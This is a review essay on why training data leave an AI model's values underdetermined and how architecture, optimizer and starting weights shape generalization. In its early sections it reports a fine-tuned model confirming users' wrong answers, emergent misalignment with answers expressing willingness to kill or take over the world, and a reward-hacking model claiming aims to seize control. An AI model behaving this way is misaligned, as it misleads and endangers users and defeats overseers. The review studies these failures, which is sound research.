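# Architecture, optimizer and data as sources of how models generalize values

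## Why training data does not settle a model's values

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers usually train it in at least two rounds, first on an enormous body of general text and then on a much smaller set of examples of the conduct they want. The second set covers only a small fraction of what users will later ask, so the model's behaviour in other situations depends on how it generalizes. Value generalization is how a model's trained dispositions about honesty, harm or whose interests come first show up in situations absent from training.

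Many patterns of behaviour are consistent with any limited set of examples, and a training run ends with only one of them. Which one could depend on the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and the data, including the text the model learned from before fine-tuning. How much each contributes matters in practice, because repeating a pretraining run costs a developer far more than changing the optimizer.

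### Training in brief

A network's architecture determines which operations it applies to its input and in what order. These operations use adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the starting weights are random, and the network is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge corpus. In fine-tuning, the starting weights are those of the pretrained model, and training continues on a new, usually far smaller dataset, such as users' questions paired with good answers.

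The loss measures how badly the model fits the examples. For language models it is typically the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so it falls as the model assigns higher probability to the text in the dataset. Test loss is the same quantity computed on text from the same source that was held out of training.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient consists of one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

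$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate (step size). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and optimizers such as Adam also rescale the step. No term in the formula refers to a situation outside the dataset.

### What counts as a value

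"Values" here means stable dispositions to choose, and the evidence for them is behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines them as a latent, stable structure of preferences that runs through a model's judgements in many contexts and that researchers must infer from its outputs. The study put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and describes each model's values as a distribution because the answers vary. On an emoji-prediction task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries over five runs, even at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Emoji prediction is only distantly related to moral choice, but measuring values also requires many samples. A value is stable if the model expresses it at a stable rate across those samples, so a single answer is weak evidence of one.

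Asking a model what it values is an unreliable way to find out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from their actual choices, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models' self-descriptions mostly express a general theory of how AI systems behave. Confessions of bad intent deserve the same suspicion. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on reward hacks, which are tricks that score well without doing the task. In one sample the model said it aimed to take control of any system it was part of, but in another it denied having any hidden goals.

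### Honest, or merely pleasing

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to check users' answers to arithmetic problems. Every user in the dataset happens to be right, so every reply confirms the user's answer. One rule that reproduces these replies is "be honest" (confirm the answer if it is correct, and otherwise correct it). Another is "please the user" (always confirm the answer). If a user says that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 7, the assistant says yes under both rules, so the loss is identical. Even a million more examples of this kind would not distinguish the two rules. But if a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, an assistant following the first rule would reply that it is 6, while one following the second would say yes.

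In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a mix of plain greatest-common-divisor problems and requests to confirm a proposed answer. Every proposed answer in the dataset was correct. After fine-tuning, the model was better at the arithmetic, but it also confirmed wrong answers more often, on greatest common divisors, on other mathematics, and to a lesser degree on capital cities and medical advice. The team counted a wrong confirmation only if the model had answered the same question correctly when asked plainly, so ignorance does not explain the result.

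The confidence intervals in this experiment were wide, and Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the model's generalization from this dataset varies a good deal from run to run. This would be expected if the examples favoured neither rule and small random differences in training determined which one the model learned. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the set-up with at least five runs per condition and added a comparison model whose training data included corrections of mistaken users, on which the two rules disagree. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same recipe as one of four ways to induce bad behaviour in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped the runs in which the first fine-tuning did not induce the bad behaviour, so their study cannot show how often models learn the pleasing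 rule.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models with the same or nearly the same test loss can behave in markedly different ways, so low loss cannot explain the behaviour people care about. On their account, the data can leave a model's values unsettled even when the model fits a vast corpus almost perfectly, not only when the dataset is small or careless.

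Their simplest demonstration uses an artificial language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define it: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training distribution. The standard measure of how far a model $q$ lies from the true distribution $p$, and the one that test loss tracks, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

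$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum weights each sequence by how often $p$ produces it. Sequences that begin with "abaa" have $p(x)=0$ and add nothing to the sum, so a model can continue "abaa" in any way without a penalty. Likewise, the training data in the arithmetic example never includes a mistaken user, so a model can respond to one in any way without a penalty.

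Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on this language and gave it prompts that broke the second rule. It completed them with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, one pushing towards the matching rule and one against it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the matching rule, so very different solutions exist at equal loss. The 43.7% figure is the one relevant to ordinary training, because nothing in the first model's loss rewarded matching counts on rule-breaking prompts. The experiment does not, however, separate the architecture's effect on that figure from the optimizer's.

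In natural text, almost any prompt has some small probability. For that case, the paper proves a result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For any distribution with this ability, there is a second distribution, at an arbitrarily small divergence from the first, that gets the answer wrong when the prompts are long enough. The proof constructs this second distribution, but it does not imply that real training would ever arrive at it.

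Models with different weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Training the larger network led to a different, flatter solution with the same pretraining loss, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%. If dispositions work as accuracy does here, even a complete record of a pretrained model's behaviour would not be enough to predict its values after fine-tuning.

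*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the honest-or-pleasing problem. It compares an honest agent, which reports what it believes most probable, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports what its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, both agents are optimal in training, and a training strategy that is indifferent between them may produce either. Real training procedures are not indifferent, since they are more likely to produce some solutions than others that fit equally well. The theorem does not establish whether this makes an honest agent more likely.

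### Inductive bias and its sources

Inductive bias is a learning process's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. A function here is a complete input-output behaviour, such as the honest rule or the pleasing rule. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* frames the question for language models as which of several policies with similar loss a model learns by default. One commenter objected that inductive bias usually refers to something much lower-level than a disposition such as scheming.

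Data influence what a model learns in two ways. The fine-tuning examples determine which functions remain possible. Pretraining data act earlier, by shaping the starting weights, which help determine which of those functions the model learns. The architecture and optimizer are the other suspected influences on which one it learns.

To separate those two, researchers compare real training with an imaginary procedure that has no optimizer at all. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, begin from the parameter-function map, the rule by which an architecture turns a setting of its weights into an input-output function. Draw weights at random from some distribution, and each function $f$ comes up with a certain probability $P(f)$. Now discard every draw that fails to fit the training set $S$. Among the functions that fit, the probabilities become

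$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. Architecture-driven bias is the preference among functions that remains under this procedure. For comparison, let $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f \mid S)$ be the probability that an actual optimizer, started from random weights and run until it fits $S$, ends at $f$. Optimizer-driven bias is the difference between $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ and $P_B$.

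Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the weight settings that fit the arithmetic assistant's training examples give the pleasing rule and 30% give the honest one. The architecture then favours the pleasing rule, 70 to 30. If SGD ends at the pleasing rule in 85% of runs, the optimizer has added 15 percentage points. If it does so in 70% of runs, the optimizer has contributed nothing to the choice between the rules, even though it found the weights that fit.

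Nobody could train a large network by the random procedure, since almost no draw would fit, but it is useful as a baseline. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call it the "dumbest possible" learning rule and study it because whatever generalization it achieves cannot come from a clever optimizer.

Architecture-driven and optimizer-driven bias are hard to separate cleanly because both depend on how large the random starting weights are. This initialization scale affects the distribution from which the imaginary procedure draws and the point where the optimizer starts, yet changing it alters neither the architecture nor the optimizer's update rule. Mingard and colleagues say that reasonable choices of distribution make little difference to $P(f)$, at least in networks built from the common ReLU units. Madhow and Wang draw uniformly from all weights between $-M$ and $M$, which requires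 choosing $M$. Architecture-driven bias is always relative to a choice of weight distribution.

Comparing a trained model with randomly drawn weights that fit the same data is harder when training starts from pretrained weights. If billions of weights were drawn at random until they fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples, the resulting model would almost certainly be useless as a language model, and the comparison would mostly measure the lack of pretraining. Sampling near the pretrained weights avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how large a neighbourhood is sampled.

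Starting weights seem better treated as a separate source, and there is evidence that they can matter more than architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 small networks of four architectures with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task quickly. One task was to learn a concept from five labelled examples. With random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and input format. With meta-learned starting weights, accuracy after a single step ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so the spread shrank by almost two thirds. However, the method also learned the size and direction of the update step, so part of the gain comes from changing the optimizer. All four architectures did badly on problems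 very different from those in meta-training.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's starting weights can determine which of two motives it acts on when its fine-tuning data fit both. The researchers gave one copy of the open model GLM-4.5-Air extra training on documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another copy extra training on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 decisions, in which the charter and profit recommended the same choice. On new decisions where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

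Data that do separate the motives have a strong effect, though. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following in the first copy to 13% and profit-seeking in the second to 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, which is another reason to judge a model's values by its choices rather than its statements.

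### Emergent misalignment

The most heavily measured case of value generalization is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and asking it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

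Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they report that Betley and colleagues originally found 20% misaligned answers on one set of eight questions and 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. Betley and colleagues had selected the eight afterwards because the behaviour on them was interesting, so the 6% figure is the better guide to how often the behaviour occurs. They also fine-tuned models on secure code and saw no such misalignment, which suggests that the cause was the insecurity of the code rather than fine-tuning on code in general.

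Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on secure code also does some damage, so they compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the difference was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, finished it by ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and by describing tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

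As with the arithmetic assistant, the training examples fit more than one rule, here "write flawed code when asked for code" and "harm people when the chance arises". The rule a fine-tuned model ends up closer to varies by model and by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven. It even varies between stages of a single pretraining run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some became measurably more misaligned, while others became slightly safer than before.

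## How an architecture favours some functions before any training

A network with random weights already computes a function, since it turns every input into some output. Drawing the weights again usually gives a different function, but some functions come up far more often than others. Under the random procedure that defines architecture-driven bias, training data only rule functions out, so any two functions that fit the data keep their original relative odds. Researchers can therefore study this bias in untrained networks.

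*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) traces these preferences to the parameter-function map, which turns many different weight settings into the same function. A network that sorts 100 photographs into cats and dogs has infinitely many possible weight settings, but there are at most $2^{100}$ ways to label the photographs. Each labelling $f$ that the network can produce corresponds to a region of weight space, and these regions can differ enormously in size. $P(f)$ is the chance that randomly drawn weights land in the region for $f$.

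### A network with two weights

A threshold unit is simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit in this example has two inputs and no bias term (a constant that many networks add to the sum, unrelated to inductive bias). Its weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero. On the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the sums are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1+w_2$.

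There are eight ways to assign a 0 or 1 to three inputs, but this unit can produce only six. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both positive, their sum is also positive, so the unit cannot output 1, 1, 0. For the same reason, it cannot output 0, 0, 1.

Each pair of weights is a point in the plane, and all directions from the origin are equally likely, so the probability of each of the other six functions is the share of a full circle that its region covers. The weights are both positive in one quarter of the circle and both negative in another. In the remaining two quarters the weights have opposite signs, and the output on (1,1) depends on which weight has the larger absolute value. The line $w_1+w_2=0$ cuts each of these two quarters in half.

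| Weights | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_1$ larger in size | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_2$ larger in size | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_2$ larger in size | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ larger in size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

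Now suppose the training set consists of one example: (1,0) gives 1. Three of the six functions fit it, and their probabilities add up to 1/2. Two of those three also give 1 on (1,1), so

$$P\big(\text{1 on }(1,1) \mid \text{1 on }(1,0)\big) = \frac{1/4 + 1/8}{1/2} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The training set does not include (1,1), and no optimizer has run, yet the unit is three times as likely to give one answer there as the other. On (0,1), the two answers are equally likely. The inputs differ because $w_1$ contributes to the output on both (1,0) and (1,1), so evidence about one of those inputs is also evidence about the other. A lookup table with a separate random weight for each of the three inputs would produce all eight functions equally often, so after the same example, both answers on (1,1) would still be equally likely.

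The figure of 3/4 also depends on the weight distribution. If the standard deviation of $w_1$ is three times that of $w_2$, the probability of a 1 on (1,1) rises to about 90%. The overall scale of the weights has no effect here, because doubling both never changes an output.

### Why the common functions tend to be simple

Nobody can measure the regions of a large network exactly, but algorithmic information theory limits how probable a complicated function can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 for input-output maps in general:

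$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the function's outputs. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on the function. If $a$ were 1, every ten extra bits of complexity would lower the upper bound on a function's probability about a thousandfold. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly estimate it by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, shortens the list of the function's outputs.

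The bound rests on five assumptions. Describing the map must take much less information than describing a typical function it produces. There must be many more weight settings than functions, and the number of functions must be large. The map must be nonlinear. It must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which compress poorly and so appear complex even though a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks generally meet the first four assumptions and describe the fifth as the least understood.

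When all five hold, the bound implies that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. It does not prove that an architecture strongly favours some functions, and a particular simple function can still be rare because the bound is only an upper limit.

To measure the preference directly, the same researchers sampled weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ possible strings. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed

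$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}}$$

where $r$ is a function's rank in order of frequency. By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws. Extended to the rarest functions, the formula gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could confirm the far end of that range. All the high-probability functions compressed well. Trained versions of the network also made more errors as the target function became more complex, and on truly random targets they did no better than guessing.

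A simple function can still produce bad behaviour. In the arithmetic assistant, always confirming the user's answer is a constant function, which is about as simple as a function can be, while the honest rule requires computing the greatest common divisor. A small network trained from random weights might therefore be expected to learn to always confirm. This argument applies less clearly to a pretrained language model, because its starting weights can already do arithmetic and the honest rule may need only a small change to them.

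### Which components matter

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small architectures and computed each network's output over a grid of two-dimensional inputs. When the outputs are displayed as a greyscale image, a simple function looks smooth and a complex one looks like noise. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the image, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

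The activation function, which a layer applies to each of its sums, had a large effect. The common ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Plain networks built with it computed simple functions at every depth and weight size that the team tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Other components had these effects:

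| Component | What it does | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output | Lowers complexity at any depth |
| Multiplicative interaction | Multiplies internal values together, as attention does in transformers | Raises complexity |
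| Extra width | Puts more units in each layer | None |

Teney and colleagues also built a network from fixed sine waves so that it had no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the team found it practically useless because it lacks a complexity bias. Ordinary networks' preference for simple functions therefore seems to come from particular components, which researchers may have kept because they work well on real data.

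These preferences persisted through training. On a modular-arithmetic task, ReLU networks solved the version whose answers varied most slowly with the input. On two versions whose answers varied faster, they reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation.

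Another of their experiments more closely resembles the problem of ambiguous values. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour, and the correct output rose with both the digit and the colour's intensity, so a network could do well by using either. In the test images, the two were no longer correlated. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations relied on the colour, the simpler feature, when the multiplier was small. They learned the digit best at an intermediate multiplier, and their accuracy on it fell again at larger ones. Changing one constant in the architecture thus changed which of two adequate rules the networks learned from the same data. However, these networks had only two layers, and neither rule involved anything like a motive.

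An architecture's biases depend on more than how simple a function is. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) trained networks to separate two classes of points that form concentric circles on a plane. The plane sits inside a space with many more dimensions, and the other dimensions contain only noise. A simple multi-layer network learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a much larger image-recognition network, seldom generalized when the orientation was random, although the shape of the circles did not change. Movahedi and colleagues attribute this to directions in the input space along which training barely changes the shape of a ResNet's response. When the informative direction was one of these, the network fitted noise in other directions instead.

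### Whether trained networks follow the same odds

Gradient descent moves the weights from their random starting point and may lead them to functions that random draws rarely produce. To test this, researchers compare $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f\mid S)$, the probability that the optimizer finds function $f$ when trained on data $S$, with $P_B(f\mid S)$, the probability that randomly drawn weights produce $f$, given that they fit $S$.

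In an early comparison of training with random drawing, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their seven-input network on 118 of the 128 possible inputs. Plain SGD often failed to fit the data, so they used Adam and a modified form of SGD. Both found particular functions about as often as their approximation of random drawing predicted, but the match depended on the size they assumed for the random weights, and was significantly worse with a standard deviation of 1 than with 10. In other experiments, the variance of the weights after SGD training was about a tenth of what they had assumed for random drawing. They suggested that SGD might favour better solutions than the parameter-function map alone would.

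Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger networks and real data, including images, film reviews and ionosphere measurements. Every task had two possible labels, and the researchers defined a network's function as the list of labels it gave to the test examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from new random weights, and counted how often each list appeared. They usually stopped a run after the first pass through the data that ended with perfect training accuracy.

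The team estimated $P_B$ with a Gaussian process instead of drawing random weights. The method uses the fact that, in an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance can be calculated from the architecture. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels gives an estimate of $P_B$, which is a Bayesian posterior.

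Among functions that fit the training set, $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The functions that SGD found most often were the ones with high $P_B$, and the same was true of Adam and three related optimizers. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason trained networks generalize and that the optimizer has a second-order effect. For example, changing Adam's batch size shifted the probabilities, but changing the learning rate could compensate.

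This may overstate the agreement. The Gaussian-process estimate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences when they sampled networks of finite width. With one loss, Mingard and colleagues compared only functions that both methods had found, and with the other they began with functions that the optimizer had found. Both comparisons would therefore miss any function that random drawing favours but training never reaches.

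### Drawing networks until one fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the approximation by drawing random networks until one classified every training example correctly, a method they call guess-and-check. On the small training sets for which this is feasible, guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues proposed what became known as the volume hypothesis, that most weight settings that fit the data also generalize well, so even a search with no bias toward such settings would usually find one.

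The hypothesis concerns total volume, so a small region around one good solution is not evidence against it. Good solutions could still be common because there are many separate small regions of them, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*.

The claim that random networks match SGD depended heavily on SGD's starting weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment with 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network. Each copy fitted 16 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and sevens and was then tested on telling the two digits apart. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original work, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, and networks found by drawing weights at random averaged 82.8%. Switching to a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights to suit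 the layer's size, raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% but did not improve the accuracy of random drawing.

The reason lies in the loss. Let $m$ be the amount by which the network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the other. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ has size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At $m=1$ the slope is about 0.27, but at $m=20$ it is about two billionths. Large starting weights produce large scores, so the gradient almost disappears once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD effectively stops. Smaller starting weights leave a large enough gradient for SGD to keep moving the decision boundary (where the network switches from one class to the other) away from the training images. The scale of the weights matters only for SGD. In the ReLU networks that Peleg and Hein used, multiplying a layer's weights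 by a positive number multiplies both scores equally, so the higher score stays higher and a randomly drawn network's prediction doesn't change.

They also ran SGD starting from networks they had found by drawing weights at random. These networks already fitted all 16 images perfectly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. Solutions that generalized as well as SGD's therefore occupied only a small part of the weight space that fitted the data. This may also help explain why Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement, because most of their runs ended soon after the network first fitted the training set.

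How much the architecture appears to contribute to these results depends on whether we compare accuracies or error rates. Random guessing would classify about 50% of zeros and sevens correctly. Random networks that fit the data score almost 33 points higher, and properly initialized SGD adds another 13.5, so the architecture contributes more to accuracy. But SGD looks more important when we compare error rates, since it cuts the rate from 17.2% to 3.7%, a reduction of almost four fifths. Error rate may be the more relevant measure for rare but serious failures.

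### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein used the same comparison to ask why a network's size affects how it generalizes. They attributed an effect to the architecture if it appeared with both SGD and random drawing, and to the optimizer if it appeared only with SGD. They tested LeNets, plain multi-layer networks and small ResNets on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

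Wider networks did better when trained with SGD. Networks drawn at random had roughly the same accuracy at every width, and their chance of fitting the training set did not change either. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which placed the decision boundary farther from the training images in wider networks. This agrees with the finding in *Neural Redshift* that width has no effect on the complexity of an untrained network's function.

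Extra layers made randomly drawn networks worse in every architecture tested, and SGD-trained networks either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training set. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, since it appeared without an optimizer. They do not conclude that depth is always harmful, because deep networks often do very well with more data. They suspect that with more data, depth would help randomly drawn networks too, but testing this was impractical.

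The match with *Neural Redshift* is weaker for depth. *Neural Redshift* found that depth generally raised complexity, but plain ReLU networks stayed simple as layers were added, and Peleg and Hein's networks used ReLUs. Either a difference appeared on their data that the complexity measures did not detect, or something other than complexity caused the harm.

Peleg and Hein's results also show that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Chiang and colleagues had corrected for the size of the networks' weights and reported that, among random networks with similar loss, wider ones do better. Peleg and Hein instead corrected for how sharply a network's output changes with its input, and found the opposite trend. They based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

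### Larger training sets

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, one in 65,536 would fit 16 labels and about one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 images and two classes.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images and ten classes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite. The algorithm estimates how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It repeatedly flips a few weights and tends to accept the change if the new combination seems rarer than the current one. After each step it raises its estimate for the combination it lands on, and it refines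 the estimates until it visits all combinations about equally often. Some runs took more than three weeks.

The table gives their results for the smallest of three architectures, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The figure for random networks is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. Gradient training here uses the whole training set at each step.

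| Dataset | Training images | Random networks | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence grows with the training set. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and a simulation method from molecular physics. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, typical solutions with low training loss generalized as well as SGD's or better, though in one case the effect disappeared in wide enough networks.

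The reconciliation is only partial. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all three architectures on both datasets, but it did not always shrink steadily. In the deeper network on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The trend also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. In the MNIST rows of the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So the gap on MNIST shrinks partly because both methods are approaching perfect accuracy.

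The new experiments also disagree with Peleg and Hein about the effects of network size. Widening the network improved the typical accuracy of random solutions in five of six comparisons, while adding a layer had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the particular networks and datasets. If so, neither the claim that width helps through SGD nor the claim that depth hurts through the architecture holds in general.

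There is now also a mathematical explanation of why random solutions can generalize in large networks with ordinary continuous weights. Madhow and Wang consider data that a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain, and draw weights uniformly from all those that let a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, fit $n$ examples. With high probability, the larger network's error rate on new inputs is at most about

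$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The idea behind the proof is that the large network can contain the small one in a great many ways. In each layer, only the weights leading into the $w$ units that do the work must take roughly the right values. If $w$ is 10 and $W$ is 1,000, that is about 10,000 of a million weights, and the other 99% can be almost anything. Solutions that contain a small, accurate network therefore fill far more of weight space than solutions that memorize the examples.

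The theorem also allows for some wrong labels, but its guarantee weakens quickly as their share grows. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly $W\epsilon$ in sufficiently deep networks of width $W$ with enough data. At a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong. The result also doesn't imply that real optimizers lack a helpful bias of their own.

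### From small networks to language models

These comparisons between training and random drawing used small networks with random starting weights, not large language models. Where the researchers sampled random solutions directly, they used at most a few hundred training images. The comparisons also measured accuracy mainly on new examples from the same source as the training set, whereas questions about values concern kinds of input that the training set never included. The coloured-digit experiment did include such inputs, but it varied the architecture without comparing SGD with random drawing.

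Untrained transformers show similar architectural preferences. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with new random weights each time. The sequences were relatively simple, with more repetition than a random string. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks. However, a tendency to repeat tokens is very different from a disposition to deceive, and pretraining changes the weights enormously.

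*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much such changes matter after training. The researchers replaced two standard nonlinear functions in a small transformer with curves fitted to a particular task, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. On decimal addition and a nested arithmetic task, the altered models learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. The standard transformer failed completely at copying sequences longer than those in its training set. A version with a different way of encoding position had some success, and fitted curves improved it further. The researchers had fitted those curves using somewhat longer sequences, so part of that gain came from the extra data used to shape the architecture.

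The gains were specific to each task, and many of the altered architectures did worse than the standard one on other tasks. On ordinary text and computer code, the improvements were consistent but small. The study did not measure dispositions. Small changes to a transformer's components would have only a modest effect on dispositions if they respond to architecture as text prediction does, but the effect could be large if they respond as the arithmetic and copying tasks do.

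## How an optimizer chooses among solutions that fit equally well

Comparing an optimizer's solutions with randomly drawn ones can show that the optimizer favours some solutions, but not why. An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to reach certain solutions over others that fit equally well, when no term in the loss rewards them. In linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add the results, mathematicians can often calculate this bias exactly.

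### Two weights and one example

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $ax_1+bx_2$. Its only training example has the input (2,1) and the target output 2, so the model fits perfectly whenever

$$2a+b=2$$

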